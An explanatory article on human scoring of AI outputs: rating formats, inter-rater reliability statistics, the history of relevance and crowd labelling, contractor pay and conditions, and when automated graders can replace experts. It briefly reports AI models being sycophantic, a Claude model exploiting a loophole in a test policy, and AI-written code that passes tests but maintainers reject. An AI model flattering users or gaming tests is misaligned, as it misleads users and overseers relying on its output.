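# Human Scoring of AI Outputs as Ground Truth: When It Is Needed, How Experts Do It, and When It Can Be Automated

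## What is manual scoring, and what makes a human score "ground truth"?

Manual scoring means having a person read an AI system's output and record a judgement of its quality or correctness. The output may be a chatbot's reply, a news summary, a piece of code or a letter from one doctor to another. The scores often serve as ground truth, meaning the judgement or fact treated as correct when measuring something else, such as a new model, a benchmark or a program that does the scoring in a person's place.

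### One answer, scored four ways

In 2023, physicians at the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in Germany answered routine questions about medicines from the hospital's clinicians. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave 70 of those questions to ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date, and had three doctors score both sets of answers. One chatbot answer recommended INR monitoring for direct oral anticoagulants. INR is a blood-clotting test that guides treatment with vitamin K antagonists, an older class of blood thinners. It is unsuitable for the newer drugs, and a doctor who relied on it could expose a patient to bleeding or a clot.

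A rater could score that answer in at least four ways:

- Pass or fail. The Hannover raters answered yes or no to the question of whether they had found any factually wrong information. The INR answer contains some, so it fails.
- A scale from 1 to 5. The same raters graded each answer's quality of information from very poor (1) to very good (5). Across the 70 questions all three gave the chatbot a median of 2 and the physicians a median of 5.
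- A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, offer one for health care with ten criteria, among them accuracy, safety, completeness and clear communication. For each, the rater chooses one of four grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the most serious flaw sets the grade. The INR answer would do badly on accuracy and safety and might still do well on clarity.
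- A choice between two answers. The Hannover raters saw the chatbot's answer beside the physician's, without labels, and picked the better one. They picked the physician's in 97% to 100% of cases.

Pass/fail judgments, ratings out of 5 and rubrics are forms of pointwise scoring, in which the rater judges one output by itself. In pairwise scoring, the rater chooses the better of two outputs. A "fail" does not distinguish a dangerous error from a trivial one, and a 2 out of 5 does not show where the fault lies. A ten-item rubric does show it, but requires ten decisions per answer. Pairwise scoring is quick, but the better of two answers may still be unsafe.

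A rater is any person who does manual scoring, and a subject-matter expert is a rater with professional knowledge of the output's field. Raters can have different levels of expertise. The Hannover raters were a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23. A gold set is a collection of outputs with trusted human scores that a team keeps for testing graders.

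An automated grader is any program that scores outputs without a person. Some follow fixed rules, such as comparing the output with a stored answer or running tests on code. Others, called model graders, LLM judges or autograders, are language models that read the output and return a verdict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes rule-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model graders handle free text better, but they vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human graders. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that some studies find systematic biases in model graders, such as a preference for longer outputs or for outputs from models of the same family.

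### Three things called ground truth

The phrase "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where scientists have used it since the 1960s for measurements taken on the ground to check what an aircraft or satellite recorded. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace how it spread into machine learning and came to cover almost any data that a project treats as true. In the scoring of AI outputs, it refers to at least three things.

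"Ground truth" can refer to three things. The first is a fact that someone can check, such as whether an airline's database holds a reservation after an agent reports booking a flight. The second is an expert's judgement. Moore and Toumpanakis explain in *Ground truth*, an entry on the reference site Radiopaedia, that radiology uses the term for both, since the label on a scan sometimes rests on pathology or laboratory results and sometimes on what experienced radiologists think the scan shows. The third is a user's preference, as when people pick the chatbot reply they like better. In that case, there may be no fact for the choice to match beyond what this group of people preferred that day.

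The distinction matters because the three can give different results for the same output. A patient may prefer a warm, fluent answer that a pharmacologist would fail, and the pharmacologist may be wrong about what a laboratory test would show.

Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction, even for checkable facts. They give the example of a program that sorts the surface of Mars into terrain types. With 14 types, it was right 74% of the time. The researchers then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, and a newly trained program was right 92% of the time. Which set of labels is right depends on what people need it for, such as choosing a landing site for a rover. Anthropic's guide describes a similar case from AI testing. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the user a better result than the test's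 designers had foreseen, but this was scored as a failure. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the three senses of ground truth are still different. Once people have fixed the question, a database lookup can settle it in a way that a second expert's opinion cannot.

Expert judgements and user preferences are therefore best treated as measurements, which need to be checked for reliability and validity. Scores are reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same ones. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure.

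### Reliability, and how to put a number on it

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the percentage of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters the raters whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

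Suppose that two raters each score 100 outputs, with this result:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 outputs, so pₒ is 0.90. Each rater passes 90 of the 100. By chance alone, both would pass an output 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This low figure reflects a real weakness, because both raters failed only 5 of the 15 outputs that at least one of them failed, and developers usually want to find the failures. If they had passed 45 together, failed 45 together and disagreed on the other 10, with each rater passing 5 of those, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

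Chrome for Developers' tutorial *Build an expert judge* advises software teams to rewrite the rubric until their experts reach a kappa of at least 0.61. This is the lower edge of "substantial" agreement on a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, with no evidence beyond their own opinion. Kappa also depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and who err independently, reach only 0.49 with two equally common categories, but 0.69 with ten. A fixed threshold is useful as a prompt to look at the disagreements, but meeting it doesn't mean the same thing in every task.

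Three other measures are common in studies of human scoring:

- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in numerical scores that comes from differences between the outputs, as opposed to differences between raters or random error.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of raters, for incomplete data and for graded scales as well as yes-or-no verdicts.
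- Macro F1 compares a grader's verdicts with reference verdicts by computing, for each category, a balance between false alarms and misses, and then averaging the categories with equal weight, so that a grader which passes everything does badly even if 90% of the outputs deserve to pass.

The Hannover study shows how much reliability can vary even when the same three raters read the same answers. Krichevsky and colleagues considered an alpha of at least 0.8 reliable and anything below 0.667 insufficient.

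| What the raters judged | Form of the score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better | Choice between two | 0.943 |
| Quality of information | 1 to 5 | 0.789 |
| Any factually wrong information | Yes or no | 0.486 |
| Quality of language | 1 to 5 | −0.160 |

The raters disagreed even on the question about facts. The specialist found errors in 39 of the 70 chatbot answers, the first-year resident in 32 and the fourth-year resident in 23. Their comments suggest that one likely cause was that they sometimes counted a missing warning as a factual error. The question did not say whether to do this. For language, the negative alpha means that the raters disagreed more than chance would predict. The specialist gave the chatbot's prose a median score of 3, while the fourth-year resident gave it a 5.

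Scores with fewer grades aren't necessarily more reliable, and the wording of the question probably matters at least as much as the number of grades. When Cornelisse and colleagues had 15 clinicians try the OMNI rubric on 250 outputs, pairs of raters chose exactly the same grade only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the scenario. After the researchers merged the four grades into "agree" and "disagree", the range rose to 59% to 80%, so much of the original disagreement was about strength rather than direction. But merging grades raises raw agreement in any case, because raters match by chance more often when there are fewer categories. In Hannover, the yes-or-no question about errors produced less agreement than the five-point scale for quality of information, though more than the five-point scale for language.

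Agreement figures also depend on whose agreement they measure. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models (their tendency to tell users what they want to hear), used human ratings as reference labels because sycophancy has no objective definition. The audit reports a kappa of 0.78 between its model grader and the consensus of the human raters, but agreement among the humans was much lower. A consensus can hide substantial disagreement between individuals, and how to handle that disagreement is a separate problem.

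### Validity, and why agreement cannot establish it

Agreement between experts does not prove that they are right. If two experts give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but if they give the same answer, they may both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry, in which disagreement rules out some possibilities about how accurate the experts are, while complete agreement rules out none.

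The Hannover raters, for example, agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better. Although the study hid the authorship of the answers, the raters identified the chatbot's as AI-written at least 98.6% of the time. The chatbot's answers were also longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. The doctors may well have preferred their colleagues' answers on the merits, given the errors they found, but a shared distrust of chatbots could have produced the same alpha.

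Lay readers show a related effect in the other direction. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated chatbot replies to patients' questions as more empathic and of higher quality than physicians' replies. They also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the actual author was, and the highest ratings to chatbot replies presented as a physician's. Such a reader's empathy score reflects both the text and the reader's beliefs about its source. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to compare two pieces of writing, but less serious if the aim is to predict how patients will react to a reply whose author is named.

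Social scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades when measuring things like ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend borrowing their procedure, which is to start with a broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument (guidelines, raters and a rule for combining scores) and only then take measurements. In Hannover the broad idea was a good answer. The definition of "quality of information" listed what the raters should consider, including sound evidence, completeness and usefulness for clinical decisions, and the instrument was three doctors with a five-point scale. Separating these steps lets people argue about each one. A patient with no view on five-point scales, for example, can still object that the definition omits something patients need.

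Abstract qualities have no universally agreed labels to check the result against, so Wallach and colleagues suggest gathering several kinds of evidence about whether the instrument is valid. These include whether it looks reasonable to an outsider, whether it covers the whole concept, whether its scores match other measures of the same thing, and whether they predict what they should.

The clearest case of human scores failing to match comes from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, under the same instructions. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed the ratings and found that each panel was internally consistent. A single crowdworker's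 scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and on coherence the reliability of the panel averages was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. Yet the two panels' averages barely correlated, at 0.01 to 0.07 across the four qualities.

The news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, and the system that wrote the summary for only about 1%, no more than chance would give. For the experts, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. The crowd's scores, however consistent, therefore could not show which system writes the best summaries. This does not prove the experts right. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, which helped bring them into agreement, and Narayanan claims only that the panels are not interchangeable. The result also comes from a single dataset. But it is enough to show that a reliable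 panel may be measuring something other than what it was hired to measure.

### What people use the scores for

Human scores have three main uses, and an unsound standard does different damage in each.

The first is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly, so the raters' preferences shape the finished model. Högberg and colleagues cite the OpenAI researchers who aligned a version of GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors and warned that those contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

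The second is evaluation, as in Hannover, where people score outputs to find out how good a system is or which of two systems is better. Scorers who misread a question or are prejudiced against machines distort the finding but do not change the model.

The third is testing a grader. A developer who wants a program to take over the scoring first compares its scores with human ones, and how closely they agree helps the developer decide whether the program can replace people. Narayanan ran this comparison on the SummEval summaries with a series of model graders. The largest had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so the same program looks moderately good or useless depending on which people supplied the ground truth. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports of AI evaluations state how the evaluators defined correctness, validated the ground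 truth, and recruited the human judges.

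## Who has scored AI outputs, and under what conditions?

People scored search results for decades before anyone scored a chatbot's answers, and several problems that rating teams face today first came up in that work.

### Relevance assessors

In the early 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, was comparing ways of indexing documents. As Robertson recounts in *On the history of evaluation in IR* (2008), Cleverdon at first avoided human judgement. He took a known document, asked its author for the question that had prompted the work, and counted a search as successful if it found that document. Earlier researchers had found it very difficult to get groups of judges to agree on which documents were relevant to a question. But critics objected that Cleverdon's test was a poor one, because a search could find the known document and still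 return many irrelevant ones. In his second experiment, Cleverdon used a single judge for each query and did not try to get the judges to agree.

That collection had 1,400 documents and 225 requests, according to *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007). Its much larger successor, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), began in 1992 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's standard collections held 800,000 to a million documents and 50 search topics. Assessors could not read every document for every topic, so they read a pool, usually the top 100 documents from each competing system, and the organisers treated everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

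Robertson writes that the main group of assessors were retired news analysts who had worked for one of the security agencies, so the task was close to their old profession. Assessors also wrote many of the topics, with explicit rules about what would count as relevant, so they knew what the imaginary searcher wanted.

Critics said that such judgements vary too much from person to person to base an evaluation on. But according to slides from NIST, the aim is to compare systems, so disagreements matter only if they change the systems' relative scores. This defence is reasonable for ranking search engines, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

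### Google's search quality raters

Google made this kind of judging an ongoing contract job. Outside companies hire the raters after a multiple-choice test on more than 180 pages of guidelines, according to a former rater in 20i's *Google Search Quality Raters*. Estimates from the search-marketing industry range from 12,000 raters, in Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, to about 16,000, in TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026*.

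One common task, according to Google, is a "side-by-side" test, in which the rater compares two sets of search results, one of them from the current version of the search engine. Raters also grade how well a result meets the searcher's need on a scale called "Needs Met". Tucker (2023), of Google's search quality team, announced an update that simplified the scale's definitions. Google uses the grades to evaluate its ranking systems, and they do not directly change a page's ranking. Google counted nearly 63,000 tests with raters in one year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*.

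A TREC assessor who had written the topic knew what it meant, while a Google rater has to guess what a stranger wanted from a few typed words. Google's long manual provides some of the guidance that TREC assessors drew from their careers as analysts. Raters now judge AI text too. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that the guidelines gained examples for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with Google's search results.

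### Mechanical Turk and ImageNet

Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, reduced the unit of work to a few seconds. Its best-known product in AI is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image recognition. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, explains that her team needed Mechanical Turk because checking the photographs would otherwise have taken about 19 years without a break. That estimate assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate photographs each, and three people checking each photograph at two per second. The team turned to crowdsourcing in the summer of 2008 and had 3 million images by December and 11 million by April 2010. According to slides from ImageNet (2017), the workforce was 49,000 people from 167 countries.

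The task was to read the definition of a category and click on the photographs that matched it. This took some attention but no professional knowledge. For instance, one category named "keyboard" meant a rack for hanging keys. Some workers skipped the definitions, so Li's team added a quiz on them.

The team also relied on votes, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). At least ten people voted on a first sample of images from each category, and the team used the results to decide how many votes the rest needed. Images of Burmese cats might need five votes, and images of cats in general far fewer. A later check of 1,500 test images found five errors.

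### The InstructGPT contractors

An ImageNet label describes the input, a photograph that exists before any model is run. Once people have agreed that the photograph shows a Burmese cat, a program can score every later model against that label. TREC's judgements were similarly reusable because the systems only ranked documents that already existed. But a model that writes produces a new text each time, and many different texts may be acceptable.

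OpenAI trained its text generator GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For most prompts, somebody had to read what the model had written in order to score it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%.

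OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part screening:

- They flagged text that was toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise sensitive, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
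- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but used their judgement to make the final choice. They were selecting people for sharing their views as well as for being careful.

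A contractor read a prompt, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. For training, contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons from a single reading, which made the method efficient.

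OpenAI gave its contractors different instructions for training and evaluation. For the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still rank higher, unless the task was a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say they really cared about the evaluation standard.

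The InstructGPT researchers told contractors to reward "epistemic humility" (admitting uncertainty), and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions. They also dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", because it forced contractors to speculate about how someone would use the text.

The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45, although ties make the true chance level uncertain. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures suggest that screening did not produce the agreement, but they do not show that it was useless, because the second group produced no training data and may have judged different comparisons.

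OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another no more often in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first, but their judgements were then no longer independent.

### Firms that recruit professionals

Scale AI and its competitor Surge AI employed thousands of people to write example replies for ChatGPT and score its answers. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that models that had learned from such scores sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. According to the feature, AI companies spent billions of dollars having professionals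 write down what a good financial analysis or advertisement looks like, because no such check exists for them.

Much of this work goes through Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. It was worth $10 billion by 2025. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists who does the better-paid work of this kind: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

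A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who invented requests a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the company that would receive the data only as "the client".

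Katya was writing the standard, a rubric that others could apply to outputs she would never see, which is a different job from ranking nine outputs. It requires someone who knows the work well enough to say what makes it good, and this partly explains the pay that recruiters now offer.

### Project Lily

Many contractors still score ordinary conversations. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published leaked documents about one such programme at OpenAI. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real prompts from ChatGPT users, sometimes with whole conversations attached. They summarise what each user seems to want, then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. The aims include making the chatbot less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

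The written summary is a sensible addition because it lets a reviewer see when a scorer has misread what the user intended. Ouyang and colleagues had warned that their contractors might do this, since they had not written the prompts.

It also means that a stranger studies what the user wrote. Cox objects that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and that most of them probably do not realise a person may read the conversation. In some of the prompts he saw, users ask the chatbot to keep what they wrote secret. The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include where the person lives.

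OpenAI replied that a model first detects and removes personal information from conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Contractors are supposed to escalate any they find. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. The privacy problem has no easy technical fix because raters often need the details that identify a user to judge whether an answer suits that user.

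Eight days later, Cox, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), reported on a wider set of OpenAI projects, some with more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work. Two of his sources said that people had lost their jobs for doing so, and one said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors he interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

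Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they had tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted it made much difference because so many other people were also rating. All of this evidence comes from a handful of anonymous accounts and some internal documents, which show that these things happen but not how often.

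### Pay and conditions

Figures for raters' pay are hard to compare because some are advertised rates, some are reported by workers, and some are recorded by researchers. The most careful independent measurement is old. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers and counted the unpaid time workers spent looking for tasks or doing work that clients rejected. More recently, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, worked with the group TechEquity on a survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. For professionals, the best-known figures come from job advertisements, such as those in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Academic projects set their own rates, as in *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for which graduates compared pairs of chatbot answers.

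| Workers | Dollars per hour | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, all kinds of task | about 2 | Median, including unpaid time | Hara and colleagues |
| US data workers | 15 | Median that workers reported | Communications Workers of America |
| Graduates comparing chatbot answers | 16 | Rate the researchers paid | *HREF* |
| Copywriters | 45 and up | Advertised rate | 凤凰网 |
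| Civil rights attorneys | 400 | Advertised rate | PYMNTS |

Hourly rates alone don't show how much workers earn. On Mechanical Turk the average client paid more than $11 an hour, but the clients who paid least posted much more of the work, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. In the union's survey, 26% of workers spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay earns about $11.76 an hour. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

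The union campaigns for these workers, and 160 survey responses and 15 interviews cannot represent the whole industry. Employers' surveys have the opposite bias. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that they had been paid fairly, but they were answering their client, and about half the team did not reply. Small, stable teams that can talk to the researchers may well be better places to work than large projects with several layers of subcontractors. Both surveys are consistent with this, but neither tests it.

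### How bad scores get in, and how teams try to catch them

Some of these conditions affect the scores directly. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater in a hurry can still tell whether an answer is fluent and well organised, but checking a date or a dosage takes time, so rushed scoring favours answers that merely sound right. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. When the standard is unclear, raters make up their own rules, as the Hannover doctors apparently did for missing warnings.

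Careless and hostile raters do a different kind of damage, as a small calculation can show. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and one rater in ten is careless or hostile.

| Raters | Correct labels with one rater | Correct labels with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 90% |
| One in ten chooses at random | 77% | 87% |
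| One in ten picks the worse answer on purpose | 74% | 83% |

Cox's saboteur was therefore probably right that one person among hundreds changes little. But if a tenth of the workforce did the same, the loss would be six or seven percentage points. Deliberate reversal does about twice as much harm as guessing.

The table also shows the appeal of having two or three people score each item. To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The real gains from adding raters are smaller than the calculation suggests. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' errors had been independent, agreement would have reached about 81%. Some comparisons are hard for everyone, and the researchers' own judgements were sometimes wrong.

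Hidden test items are another common check. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) describes how an expert labels some items in advance and the organisers mix them in with the real ones. In *LSUN* (2015), an image-labelling project, more than a quarter of each batch was for quality control (55 images, alongside 150 real ones).

For *Crowdsourcing Lung Nodules Detection and Annotation* (2018), workers looked for possible tumours in videos of chest scans, and were paid 30 cents only if they also marked a gorilla that the researchers had planted in the video. Marking the gorilla showed that a worker was watching, but not that they could recognise a nodule. Test items for chatbot answers have a similar limit, because they need an obviously right verdict. *HREF* required applicants to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right, and recruited 16 of the 50 people it tested. Passing such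 a test is weak evidence that someone can judge well when both answers are plausible.

The remaining method is to have workers check one another. For ImageNet photographs, one person drew a box around an object, a second checked that the box was correct, and a third checked that every object had a box. The second and third workers were also given hidden test images to catch careless checking. This method works well when checking a task is quicker than doing it, as with boxes. But to check a rating of a chatbot's answer, a reviewer has to read and judge the answer again.

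Most of these defences don't catch raters who secretly use AI. A language model will probably pass easy test items, and two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot may agree more than two who think for themselves. Their scores look like human judgements but reflect the model's biases, such as a preference for longer answers. The problem is worst when researchers use the scores to test a model grader, since the grader may agree with the supposed ground truth only because another model wrote it.

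OpenAI's projects rely on reviewers to catch raters who use AI. Under internal rules that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the rules describe as unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell the rater what made them suspicious, in case it helps others avoid detection. As a result, an honest rater who writes quickly and uses dashes can't know which suspicions to answer.

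## Which outputs need a human to score them?

An output needs a human scorer when no cheaper method can determine whether it is good enough. On the podcast of Epoch AI, a research institute that builds AI benchmarks, the engineer Tom Adamczewski groups benchmarks by whether an algorithm, a language model or a person scores them. The algorithmic group is worth splitting further because different mechanical checks miss different things.

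| What can check the output | Example | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| An exact answer | A multiple-choice science question | The final answer matches a stored one |
| A program's tests | A fix for a software bug | The code behaves correctly in the cases tested |
| A formal proof checker | A proof in a formal language such as Lean | The conclusion follows from the assumptions |
| A reference text | A summary or translation | The output resembles one that a person wrote |
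| Only a reader's judgement | A research plan or a graphic | Nothing, until somebody reads it |

One output can belong in several rows. A letter about tax, for example, may contain a figure that a program can check and advice that it can't.

### What each check misses

An exact-answer check does not measure how the model reached its answer or whether it told the user what else they needed to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the usual rules require the seller to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent did not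 mention this deadline, yet a program comparing its conclusion with the stored answer "either date" would have passed it. The omission is real, though Surge has an interest in such examples because it sells expert labour to AI companies.

AISI's broader objection to short questions with one correct answer is that they measure knowledge, which alone doesn't make a model helpful to a scientist. AISI therefore designed long-form tasks in which the model has to give a user useful instructions in a scientific setting. Experts write grading guidance in advance and the scoring is then automatic, so most of the human judgement comes before the model runs.

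Code tests cover only the cases their programmer thought of. OpenAI also warns that tests from open-source projects sometimes reject valid solutions, because they were written to check one particular change and not every way of solving the problem. Tests work best when the specification is complete. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and the AI evaluator METR, a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original on any input to see what the new program should produce, so a person has little left to judge about the program's behaviour.

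A formal proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced that its new AI had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A checker can establish that such a proof is valid without anyone reading it, but a person still needs to read the formal statement to confirm that it expresses the intended theorem.

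Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose the person or model translating it into formal language accidentally requires n to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number meets that condition, so the formal statement is trivially true, and the checker will accept a very short proof of it. A mistake in a definition can have the same effect and is harder to spot. The risk is greatest when a model writes both the statement and the proof of a new result. Even then, a mathematician can usually check the statement and its definitions much faster than the whole proof.

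Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose still need human judges. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two judges score each solution using a detailed rubric, which they revise when something unexpected comes up. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, points out that Google submitted its AI's solutions anonymously to this process. He considers it an excellent benchmark that was easy to set up because the judges were already there.

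Comparing an output with a reference text is a weak automatic check for open-ended writing. Older metrics count the words the two share. If the reference is "The drug is not safe in pregnancy", the dangerous output "The drug is safe in pregnancy" shares six of the reference's seven words, while the correct output "Pregnant women should avoid this medicine" shares none. The research organisation RAND concludes that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks that need a rubric, but it also describes expert grading as slow and expensive, which is why people keep looking for substitutes.

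A reference can still help a human scorer. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Burnham says many early failures were obvious, as when an agent asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob. He expects the judging to get harder as the differences become finer.

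### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how far automated scoring can differ from expert judgement. METR suspected that AI looks more useful than it is because benchmarks favour work that a program can score. It had an AI agent attempt 18 issues (reported bugs or requested changes) from two open-source software projects. METR scored the code with tests written by the programmers who had originally resolved the issues, and its own staff also reviewed the code manually using a rubric.

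For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 500 real bug fixes from popular Python software. Each maintainer reviewed proposed changes on GitHub, as in their normal work, and either accepted them or asked for revisions. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

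The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the human baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68 = 50%.

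On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for how strict they are with human work.

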